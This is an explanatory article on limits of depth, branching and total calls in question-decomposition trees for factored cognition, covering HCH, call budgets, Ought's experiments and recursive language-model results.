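# Limits on depth, branching and total calls in question-decomposition trees

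## Question trees, bounded workers and three kinds of limit

Factored cognition is research into whether a group can solve a hard problem when each member handles one small piece and sees little of the rest. The members, called workers, may be people or language models. One worker receives the main question, splits it into subquestions and passes them on. Other workers answer these or split them again, and send their answers back up until the first worker can answer the main question. The questions form a tree, and someone has to decide how large it may grow.

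*Factored Cognition*, an introduction by Ought, the research non-profit that ran several of the early experiments, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes and a computer can answer many questions, but probably not one about a field of physics she has never heard of. Suppose she can give up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. She gains up to 25 hours of work. If every copy can consult 100 further copies, the tree contains 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work, although nobody in it has thought for longer than fifteen minutes. The experiments test whether those hours achieve anything close to what one person could in 2,500 hours of continuous thought.

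A small tree can start from the question of whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, which appears in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). A language model can split it into three questions: what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big an average Great Dane is, and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. A worker could answer any one of these without knowing that it was part of a larger question.

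### Why researchers keep the whole out of sight

The interest in such trees comes from AI safety. People who train an AI system have to judge its answers, which gets harder as the system comes to know more than they do or writes more than they can read. If a group can split the judging into pieces small enough for one person to check, no single overseer has to match the system. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used this idea in a training scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. An overseer answers questions with the help of several copies of the current AI system. Developers train a new system to reproduce their combined answers, and copies of the new system become the next helpers. Ought adds that training a model on deliberation requires records of deliberation, and the only concrete way its researchers know to get them is to have people think by taking explicit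 actions in narrow contexts.

The division of labour can apply to producing an answer (factored generation) or to judging one (factored evaluation). Ought (2020) tested factored evaluation in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and backed the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge then saw one step of the argument but not the review.

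A judge who had read the review could have decided directly whether the claim was true, and the experiment would have measured that judge's reading. The experimenters withheld the text to imitate the case they cared about, in which no overseer can take in all the material. Separate contexts may also help with bias. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* points out that a language model that sees only a subquestion cannot use details in the original question, such as demographic ones.

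The restriction can keep relevant evidence from judges. One false claim that Ought's judges faced was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations contained the words "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. A reader of the full review would have noticed that one of them was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered through the text and did not fit into a 200-character quotation.

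Current language models use the same structure because a model can attend to only so much text at a time. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes a model with two extra commands. One opens a new context that contains only the subquestion, and the other discards the working and returns only the answer to the parent. The learning experiments in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also use this design. A worker's workspace is what the worker can see and write on while handling one question, such as a web page for a volunteer or an active context for a model.

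### HCH, weak and strong

Theorists prefer to study an idealised tree with no limit on its size. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. This arrangement is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

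This definition doesn't guarantee an answer. If Hugh always passes every question on unchanged, the tower of Hughs is infinite and no one in it does any work. Vaniver, a commenter under the post, described a habit that can produce answers, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and splits whatever is too complicated. Given a conjecture, for example, he asks for proofs of lemmas A, B and C. The copy who receives A asks for three smaller lemmas, and a copy further down sees how to prove one of those and does so. Christiano conceded that when the chain of questions never ends, the definition does not single out one process, because many patterns of answers are consistent with it. A depth limit removes this problem because the workers on the last level have nobody to ask.

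Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, describes two forms of HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which differ in what workers may pass to each other. In weak HCH, questions and answers are plain text, no longer than a worker can read and write. Strong HCH adds pointers, which are short labels that stand for text of any length. That text may itself contain pointers.

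Suppose the root question is why a character in a long novel leaves her husband. In weak HCH, the root worker has fifteen minutes and cannot send the novel to anyone. The worker can copy out a page or two and ask about those, so the tree will find the answer only if she happens to choose the right pages. In strong HCH, she receives the question "Why does the heroine of #1 leave her husband?", where #1 points to the book. Without needing to open it, she can ask which chapters of #1 show the couple quarrelling. The worker who gets that question opens #1, finds a list of pointers to chapters, and asks one subquestion per chapter or group of chapters. Only workers near the bottom of the tree read any prose. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a similar case, in which the worker unfolds a summary of a book a few sentences at a time.

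Many people use "HCH" for the weak form, but Christiano came to use it for the strong one. His strong version also lets a worker send follow-up messages to a copy it has already consulted, which the definition based only on pointers does not require.

### Depth, branching and total calls

Nobody can run HCH, so experiments have to use a smaller version, which can be limited in depth, branching and total calls. Depth is the number of levels of subquestions below the root, so a root alone has depth 0. Branching is the number of subquestions a worker asks from one question. Total calls is the number of calls in the whole tree, where a call is one piece of work given to one worker.

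Ought's taxonomy has a small example that shows all of these. The root question is "What is 351 * 5019?" Its worker asks for 300 × 5,019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5,019 and gets 250,950. The worker then asks someone to add these two numbers and 5,019, and replies with the sum, 1,761,669. The tree has depth 1, branching 3 and four questions. It takes four calls if one person stays at the root and waits for each answer, but seven if a fresh person takes over the root workspace every time an answer comes in, because the root alone then needs four.

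For a full tree, in which every question above the last level has exactly *b* subquestions, the number of questions follows from the depth *d*. The root is one question, the next level has *b*, the one below it *b*², and the last has *b*^*d*. The sum, for any *b* greater than 1, is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

With *b* = 3 this gives 13 questions at depth 2, 40 at depth 3 and 121 at depth 4. Each further level multiplies the total by *b* and adds one. Most of the questions are on the last level, such as 81 of the 121 at depth 4. The formula gives a maximum, because in practice some workers answer directly, which ends their branches early.

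The total number of calls also differs from the number on the longest path. In the tree of 121 questions, a path from the root to the last level passes through five. If workers on the same level can work at the same time, the experimenter's waiting time depends on the longest path, though she still pays for every call in the tree.

A limit on total calls does not fix the tree's shape. At one call per question, 13 calls are enough for the full three-way tree of depth 2, a root with twelve subquestions, or a chain of thirteen workers in which each asks one question of the next. Ought writes *f*(*x*, *n*) for a process that solves task *x* with at most *n* calls to a worker, and HCH is the case in which *n* has no bound. The designer can give the root worker all *n* calls as a call budget to divide among subquestions. Depth and total calls also have different effects on what an ideal tree can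 compute.

### How sources count depth

The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano what HCH could do if each person had one day to think and ten queries, with "10 levels in total". Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it doubted this, saying one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would be doing all day.

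The size of this tree depends on whether the root counts as one of the ten levels. If it does, the depth is 9 and the full tree has about 1.1 billion questions, which would take about three million years of work at a day each. If there are ten levels below the root, the tree has about 11 billion questions and takes ten times as much work.

Published papers differ in the same way. Ought's programming tutorial, *Recursive amplification*, uses the convention above, in which depth 0 means that the model just answers and depth 1 means one layer of subquestions. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses compatible numbers for a system in which a model writes code that can send parts of a long text to further models. At depth 1 the further models are ordinary ones that cannot make sub-calls, which become possible only at depth 2. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026),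 a reproduction of that work, keeps the same count.

Yang and colleagues instead count the contexts that are open at once, including the root, so a model that makes no recursive calls has depth 1. Their introduction, however, uses "depth 1" for a model that does recurse. The depth count in Ought's film-review experiment is also off by one, because its depth-1 trees add only quotations to the root claim, which still leaves a single step to judge. Subclaims first appear at depth 2, where the trees had 4.2 steps on average, one for the root and a little over three for the subclaims.

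| Tree | Depth as defined above | Ought, tutorial | Zhang and colleagues; Wang | Yang and colleagues, formal definition | Ought, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, or 1 with quotations |
| Root and subquestions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Subquestions have subquestions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | not built |

### Four complexity classes

Theorists describe the power of a tree by the hardest class of problems it can solve. They classify yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory an algorithm needs grows with *n*, the length of the input. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, bounds it. Exponential growth, such as 2^*n*, eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*.

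P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. It includes checking the result of a multiplication, such as whether 1,761,669 is the product of 351 and 5,019.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, however long finding the proof takes. The usual example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but the number of possible assignments doubles with each new variable.

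PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory and any amount of time. One example is a game version of SAT in which two players take turns setting the variables. The first player tries to satisfy every condition and the second tries to break one, and the problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win.

EXP, also written EXPTIME, is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Yang and colleagues give the example of deciding whether the player to move in Go can force a win on a board of arbitrary size. This is one of the hardest problems in the class.

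Each class contains the ones before it. P is provably smaller than EXP, and theorists widely believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before it.

To apply these classes to question trees, theorists model the worker as a polynomial-time algorithm. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger assumes a person who can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it. The approach goes back to the paper by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues that proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A polynomial-time worker gets more time for longer questions, unlike a volunteer who has fifteen minutes for any question.

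## Deciding what to count and how to enforce it

Before choosing a limit, a designer has to decide what to count and who keeps the count. Ought's notation *f*(*x*, *n*), in which *n* is the most calls a procedure may use on the question *x*, limits only the total. Ought wanted a guarantee that for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of work will reach that quality. That requires specifying how the procedure behaves for a finite *n*, such as 8 or 800.

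### A chain of workers or a tree

The calls can simply follow one another. For three calls, Ought writes this iterative form as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))),

where H is a person with fifteen minutes. The innermost H goes first. She receives the question, the number of calls that will remain after hers, and a placeholder where the draft answer will go. The next worker receives the question, the number 1 and the first worker's draft. The last worker sees a 0 and has to finish.

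The recursive form is a question tree limited to *n* calls in total. Workers in a chain all see the full question, and everything they learn has to fit into notes that the next worker can read in time. Workers in a tree see only their own subquestion and can work at the same time, but the tree adds the difficulty of deciding how many calls each subquestion gets.

Ought tried the chain on 103 volunteer programmers in late 2018, an experiment Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then handed the notes and code to someone new. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The group started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Only 25 problems had a chain of more than five people, so some attempts may have failed because the chain was too short, although the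 longest chain, with 41 players, also failed.

One player recalled documents that took the full ten minutes to read. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the whole problem. Such a step is already a subquestion, and a decomposition tree requires steps of this kind.

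### Depth counters, shared counters and budgets

The easiest limit to program is a depth counter. In Ought's tutorial code, each question has a number, which the program reduces by one at every level. When the number reaches 0, the model answers the question without asking subquestions. This guarantees that every chain of questions ends, and the program doesn't have to track the rest of the tree.

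A depth counter doesn't limit how many subquestions a worker asks, or stop it from asking the same thing twice. A root with depth 1 could ask ten thousand questions. In Wang's tests at depth 2, one model spent 741.5 seconds on a question about which of two labels was more common, because it kept making new calls to check answers it already had. Branches under a depth counter don't share a call budget, so one can't use up another's calls, but the experimenter pays for all of them.

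A single global counter limits the total directly. Every call anywhere in the tree reduces it, and the work stops when it reaches zero. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, uses this rule to cap AI agents' spending in dollars. Agents that refer to the same named budget share one allowance. If each agent had its own copy, starting more agents could multiply the amount a run spends.

The global counter doesn't restrict the tree's shape, but it lets one branch use up the calls that other branches need. Suppose the root worker has 8 calls for 351 × 5,019 and begins by asking for 300 × 5,019. The worker who gets this asks for 3 × 5,019, the next asks for 3 × 5,000 and 3 × 19, and a worker further down asks for a check of each product. Once this branch has used seven calls, the counter is at zero, and no worker ever gets 50 × 5,019. If the branches run simultaneously, the calls go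 to whichever workers ask fastest.

A call budget prevents this by giving each worker a limited number of calls to divide among her subquestions. When she asks a subquestion, she sets the maximum number of calls it may use. The answer comes back with the number it did use, and only those calls are deducted from her budget. Ought credits the rule to code that Paul Christiano wrote for ALBA, a proposed scheme for training an AI system to act as its overseers intend. In *alba*, Christiano ran the scheme with stand-ins for AI capabilities he did not have, to make each step precise.

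A budget also limits depth. Each call uses one unit of the budget, so a subquestion always has fewer calls than its parent had, and a tree with 8 calls can't go deeper than 7. Ought's *Patchwork*, an early command-line program for question trees, had no budgets. It could repeat a user's earlier actions automatically, which made infinite loops possible, so its developer had to add a separate check for them. According to the project's notes, strictly decreasing budgets would have made the check unnecessary.

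### A multiplication with eight calls

Ought's multiplication example shows how the balance changes. The root worker stays at her workspace and waits for each answer, so her work counts as one call. The allowances are only examples.

| Step | Allowance | Balance while waiting | Used | Returned | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root worker starts on 351 × 5,019 | – | – | 1 | – | 7 |
| 300 × 5,019 = 1,505,700 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
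| 50 × 5,019 = 250,950 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The root worker replies with 1,761,669 and has four calls left. If she were answering a subquestion, the unused calls would go back to her parent.

Now suppose that the worker on 300 × 5,019 uses every call she is given. If her allowance is 3, the root has 4 calls left, which is more than enough because the two remaining subquestions need only one each. The root could therefore give her as many as 5. If it gives her 6 and gets none back, 50 × 5,019 takes the last call and the worker at the root has to do the addition herself. A branch can't use more calls than its parent allowed, so the result depends on how well the parent guesses.

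Language models tend to underestimate how much more they will need to finish a task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on four kinds of task, then replayed each run and asked the model at every turn how much more it would need. Underestimates were more common than overestimates in all twenty combinations of model and task. These models were estimating the rest of a job they had already begun, whereas a parent dividing a budget has to estimate jobs that nobody has started.

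Refunds help only if workers stop early, and they may not agree that they should. In its experiments with Mosaic, a web app that budgeted time, Ought (2018) found that participants needed a norm on whether to use a subtree's whole budget or return what they could not use well. They proposed several norms but did not consistently follow any.

### Why the total holds

The whole tree stays within the root's budget if each parent's budget covers its own work plus the budgets of all its children. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this for teams of AI agents. A worker with no subquestions uses at most her own budget. If every child's subtree stays within the child's budget, then the parent's own work and its children's subtrees together fit within the parent's budget. Repeating this step level by level from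 the bottom gives the result for the root.

With refunds, the sum that must stay within the budget is the worker's own calls, plus the calls used by finished subquestions, plus the allowances of subquestions still open. In the multiplication, just before the addition returns, this sum is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the budget is 8. The root's own call and the three allowances add up to 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 9, but this is allowed because some of those calls were refunded to the root and then allocated again.

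*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running teams of agents whose budget limits are only partly proved. The system is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and one of its checked theorems is that a subtree of agents can't spend more than its root's budget. The theorem covers a single batch of loans. According to the paper, later loans and returns need a further condition. A human can also raise an agent's budget, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

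When subquestions run in parallel, it matters when the program deducts calls. If it deducts them only when answers return, a root with 7 calls could allot all 7 to each of three workers. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents that hand work to one another, avoids this by subtracting a child's allowance from the parent's budget at the handover. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a child. The next version fixed this.

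### When the calls run out

One way to enforce a limit is to require a worker who can't ask anything more to answer. The depth counter in Ought's tutorial works this way. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments with a similar rule, in which a judge could put up to six questions to two experts and then had to choose between their answers. This rule guarantees that the tree finishes, but the parent who receives an answer can't tell a guess from a well-supported answer unless the worker adds how sure she is.

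The worker could instead return "I don't know". The parent then knows the answer is missing and can try another route or ask again with a larger allowance. But the failure has to reach someone who can act on it. Patchwork let a worker pass on a pointer to an answer that did not exist yet, and its developer foresaw workers receiving questions like "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" The suggested remedy was to prepare two versions of the parent's next step, one for success and one for failure. The program would continue with the more likely version and go back if it turned out to be wrong.

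Models also have to recognise that they are failing. Lin and colleagues let five models declare a task impossible at any turn. On multi-step search questions, three of them never correctly flagged a run that was going to fail, so a designer can't count on models to say "I don't know". Across the tasks, warnings tended to come only in the last fifth of a failed run. Stopping at the first warning would still have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) in failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

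In its experiments with people, Ought also ended some branches by giving them to an oracle participant. It added oracles to Mosaic because most trees were unfinished when the hour-long sessions ended. An oracle had all the background material and no budget limit. Oracles answered the subquestions that would have taught the experimenters least about whether decomposition works, and the other workers answered the rest.

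Using an oracle whenever a budget runs out would reverse that choice. The branches that exhaust their budgets are often the ones that bounded workers find hard, so the oracle would take over where the experimenters could learn something. Ought later considered having adversaries choose which subtrees to expand, with oracles answering the others. The adversary would win if it found a case where decomposition failed.

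A global counter may also leave no calls for using the answers that have already arrived. Docker's agents stop altogether when the first applicable budget runs out. A designer who wants an answer from every run has to reserve calls for the workers higher in the tree.

### Telling workers what remains

A worker needs some idea of a budget's size to divide it, but can work under a depth counter without knowing its value. In Ought's tutorial, for example, the model is never given the number that determines whether it may ask subquestions.

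Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, measured how much a single web-search agent gains from seeing how many calls it has left. Their agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a fixed number of searches and of page visits for each question. Without this information, raising both limits from 30 to 100 increased its average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. Showing it the used and remaining calls after every step raised accuracy from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent at a limit of 100, and from 10.3 to 12.8 per cent at a limit of 10. With the counts, the agent was about as accurate at a limit of 10 as it was at 100 without them.

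The display came with advice on how to behave at different budget levels, so the numbers alone may not explain the gain. The agent also didn't have to divide its calls among subquestions. Even so, a larger budget may do little for workers who don't know they have it, and researchers who compare two limits without showing them to the workers could wrongly conclude that extra calls are useless.

Showing the balance makes it harder for a system to reuse earlier work. Patchwork saved what a person did in a given situation and repeated it when the same situation came up again. If the balance is part of the situation, a question asked with 7 calls left is a different case from the same question with 8 left, and a person has to answer it twice. The project's notes suggest rounding the displayed budget to the nearest power of 10, as Christiano did in some programs, or putting the number behind a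 pointer so that only workers who need it open it. Rounding works badly for small budgets, because a worker with 8 calls would see 10 and might promise more than she has. The program would still have to enforce the exact figure.

### Waiting for answers

The multiplication table is based on the assumption that the root worker can wait without using up her fifteen minutes. If her clock kept running, the whole tree would have to finish within fifteen minutes, and delegating would gain her little. But if the experimenter pauses the clock, the worker can keep thinking while she waits, so she can think for more than fifteen minutes in total. This problem matters less for a language model, which does no work on a question while its program waits for other calls.

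Ought preferred to pause the clock and replace the worker. One person works until they ask a subquestion, and someone new takes over the workspace when the answer arrives. Anything the first person did not write down is lost, so workers need room for notes. Each workspace in the tree then becomes a short iterative chain of workers.

Replacing the root worker after each subquestion uses more of the budget. The multiplication now takes seven of the eight calls, with four workers at the root. After the first worker asks for 300 × 5,019, the job still needs five calls apart from answering that question: three for more root workers and one for each of the two remaining subquestions. She can therefore allot at most two calls to the first question, whereas a root worker who stayed could allot five. If she allotted three, as in the table, and none came back unused, there would be no call left for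 the last root worker to read the sum.

A worker could also write a small program to combine the answers, then leave without waiting for them. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), a parent agent can write a script that starts its subagents and assembles their results once they have all finished. This method suits multiplication because the worker knows in advance that the products will need to be added. It fails when she has to read one answer before deciding what to do next.

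### Budgets for workspaces that reopen

All of these rules assume that a subquestion closes when its answer comes back. Ought's March 2018 taxonomy also covers workspaces that stay open. Each one starts with the answer "I don't know", and later workers improve it a little at a time, which lets them correct early mistakes. When an answer changes, the program marks the parent workspace as out of date so that someone will revise it.

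Ought did not know how budgets should work in this setting. Its best guess was that a subquestion should start with a small part of its parent's budget and receive more later. Each increase would mark the workspace as out of date, so a worker would look at it again, and workspaces could still return calls they did not need. Someone also has to choose which workspace gets the next call. The workers can't do this because each of them sees only one workspace. Ought suggested that cycling through all the workspaces might be enough in theory, but expected the choice of workspace to have a large effect on efficiency.

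A refund of unused calls is hard to define when any answer may later be revised. A subquestion that returns its unused calls has none left for correcting its answer. A correction also requires a call for the parent to process it, and another for each workspace between the parent and the root. A budget for such a tree would have to reserve calls for corrections that may never happen, and Ought gave no rule for how many.

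## Setting the depth limit

When the task is to read something, the length of the material sets a minimum depth. Suppose the material has size *S*, every worker divides her part evenly among *b* subquestions, and a single worker can handle a piece of size *s*. After *d* levels of splitting, each piece has size *S*/*b*^*d*. The workers on the last level can read their pieces only if this is no larger than *s*, so

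d ≥ log_b(S/s), rounded up.

In Ought's film-review experiment, a review could run to 5,000 characters, and most judges saw no more than 400 characters of evidence. With *b* = 3, the pieces shrink to 1,667, then 556, then 185 characters, so the tree needs depth 3. With *b* = 4, they shrink to 1,250 and then 313, so depth 2 is enough. The wider tree also uses fewer questions, 21 instead of 40. If the root worker asked 13 subquestions, depth 1 would be enough, with 14 questions in all.

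### Answers, cuts and scattered evidence

The tree with 13 subquestions would be useless in practice, because the root worker also has to read the answers. If she has room for 400 characters, each of the 13 answers can be only 30 characters long, or about five words. In general, a worker with room for *s* characters can use at most *s*/*a* answers of length *a*. She can therefore ask four subquestions if the answers are 100 characters long, which requires a tree of depth 2, but only two if they are 200 characters long, which requires depth 4.

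A worker who can read only 400 characters can't divide a 5,000-character text herself, so either a program has to divide it or the workers need pointers to parts of it. Cutting at paragraph breaks produces uneven pieces, and whether the depth is sufficient depends on the largest one.

More depth doesn't help when the evidence is scattered, as it was in the review of the film about activists. Each further split gives a worker a smaller piece with fewer clues, so a tree that reaches the minimum depth can still miss the answer.

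### Novels, where length decided the depth

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The models could read up to 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 pieces of around 600 tokens, where possible at chapter boundaries or other breaks, and the model summarised each piece in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise, and joined the results in groups of up to eight, repeating this last step until one summary was left.

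Two hundred pieces give about 20 summaries at the next level, then about three, then one, so the tree usually had depth 3. The formula gives the same result, since log₁₀ 200 is 2.3, which rounds up to 3. The depth followed from the book's length, so nobody had to choose it, and an unusually long book produced a tree of depth 4 or more.

The pieces were much shorter than the model's limit, partly to leave room for other text. With each piece, the program supplied as many summaries of earlier passages as would fit, to give the model some idea of the story so far. This helped, but the model still made mistakes that a reader of the whole chapter would have avoided. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with themes such as growing resentment, where each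 detail is too minor to get into a chapter summary.

Going up the tree also lost information. Wu and colleagues tested the summaries by having another model use them to answer questions about the books. Its answers scored 21.0 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, when it used the joined summaries from one level below the root, and 18.5 when it used the final summary. For some questions, a designer may get a better answer from the level below the root.

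People who had read the books rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 just over 5 per cent of the time, and ratings for whole books were well below those for the individual steps. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that accumulate from level to level. They still had good reason to accept the extra levels, because without decomposition they would have had to pay people to read entire novels, at more than 50 times the cost per training example.

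### Film reviews, where the experimenters chose the depth

In Ought's experiment with film reviews, the length of the text didn't determine the tree's depth, because an expert had already picked out the evidence for the judges. If a tree had three subclaims, each with 400 characters of quotations and rebuttals, the judges together saw 1,200 characters, about a quarter of a long review.

Judges evaluated each claim alone (Ought's depth 0), with quotations (depth 1) and with subclaims (depth 2). Comparing depths 1 and 2 therefore tests whether one layer of subclaims helps.

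Ought built trees for 51 reviews and analysed the 49 for which at least four people had judged every step. An expert considered 24 of the 49 claims at least 90 per cent likely to be true, and the other 25 at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The judges made 2,722 judgments: 826 of claims alone, 344 of claims with quotations and 1,552 of steps in the trees with subclaims. For each judgment, they gave the probability that the claim or subclaim was true, given the evidence shown.

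Ought combined the judgments on each step by taking a chosen percentile of them. For example, if four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent. A step passes if this number is above a threshold, and the tree passes only if every step does. This rule suits an experiment whose main aim was to avoid accepting false claims.

| Ought's depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
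|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 59 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 69 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 23 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges' combined verdict accepted. Accuracy is the share of all claims classified correctly. Accuracy appears to rise steadily with depth, though rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The judges who saw only the claim had no basis for judging it. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false they got 20 of 51 right.

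Ought says that it restricted the analysis to 49 trees, but the counts add up to 51 each for depths 0 and 1 and to 49 for depth 2, so the rows don't seem to cover exactly the same claims. Classifications were correct for 33 of 51 claims at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2.

Ought also chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the pair that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 per cent. Other choices give very different results. For the trees with subclaims, the 1st percentile with a threshold of 29 gives an accuracy of 0.67, the 25th with 50 gives 0.59, and the median with 75 gives 0.55, the same as with the claim alone.

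The best setting for depth 2 uses the 1st percentile, which is almost the same as taking the most sceptical judge on each step. Judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read, with average estimates above 50 per cent even for most false claims, so one judge's doubt was informative. But Ought had not fixed the number of judges per step, and the lowest of ten judgments will usually be lower than the lowest of four.

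Another weakness of the comparison between depths 1 and 2 is that judges who decided whether subclaims supported the main claim saw up to 600 characters, while judges at depth 1 saw up to 400. Depth 2 had this advantage, yet Ought concluded that its results did not show a significant difference. The experiment supports the claim that seeing some evidence helps judges recognise some false claims, but it offers little evidence that dividing the argument into subclaims helps them further.

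### Why Ought wanted deeper trees

Ought nevertheless thought that larger trees would do better, because of the mistakes it found. At the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, the procedure rejected twelve true claims, and in six of these cases the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For instance, one reviewer praised a film about everyday indifference by describing a series of scenes. The paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality. A deeper tree would have room to discuss what the scenes suggest together.

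Under the same settings, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these trees individual steps were too complicated for them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. None established that the politics excited the reviewer, who cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Another level could have isolated the question of what excited the reviewer. Ought also proposed letting critics answer with their own claims, backed by quotations, because critics in the experiment could only quote the review and could not point out a gap in the reasoning.

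Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would work for more claims than depth-2 trees, and eventually for claims about whole collections of books. Testing this would take another experiment, because the experts, who were Ought employees, had been told to write the existing claims to suit depth-2 trees.

### Language models at depths 0 to 3

Experiments with language models have gone deeper. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the root model initially receives only basic information about the long text, such as its length and a short extract, and must write code to explore the rest. The default depth limit is 1, but the paper's current version compares limits from 0 to 3. At 0, the root model can still run code but can't call other models. At 2 or 3, a call that reaches the limit becomes an ordinary model call.

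The tests used the open model Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering GPT-5's subquestions. In CodeQA, the models answer multiple-choice questions about a code repository, and in BrowseComp-Plus they combine facts from a few of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, they classify nearly every line of a text and compare totals, and in OOLONG-Pairs they list all pairs of users who meet a condition. Scores are percentages, except for OOLONG-Pairs, which uses F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

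| Task | Length in tokens | Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000–4.2 million | GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| | | Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6–11 million | GPT-5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| | | Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | GPT-5 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| | | Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
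| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| | | Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 improved on every task when it could use one layer of subquestions. It gained substantially from a third layer only on OOLONG-Pairs, where the average cost per question rose only from 33 cents at depth 1 to 39 cents at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder did worse at depth 2 than at depth 1 on three of the four tasks, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its syntax errors. When a model lower in the tree writes faulty code, its failed output goes to the model that called it.

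Length alone would have predicted these results poorly. An OOLONG-Pairs text takes up about an eighth of GPT-5's 272,000-token limit, so the minimum depth is 0, but the task is difficult because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries. A BrowseComp-Plus collection is more than 20 times the limit, yet GPT-5 scored 88.0 without any subquestions because its code could search for the few relevant documents and no model had to read the rest. The minimum-depth formula applies only when models have to read the whole input.

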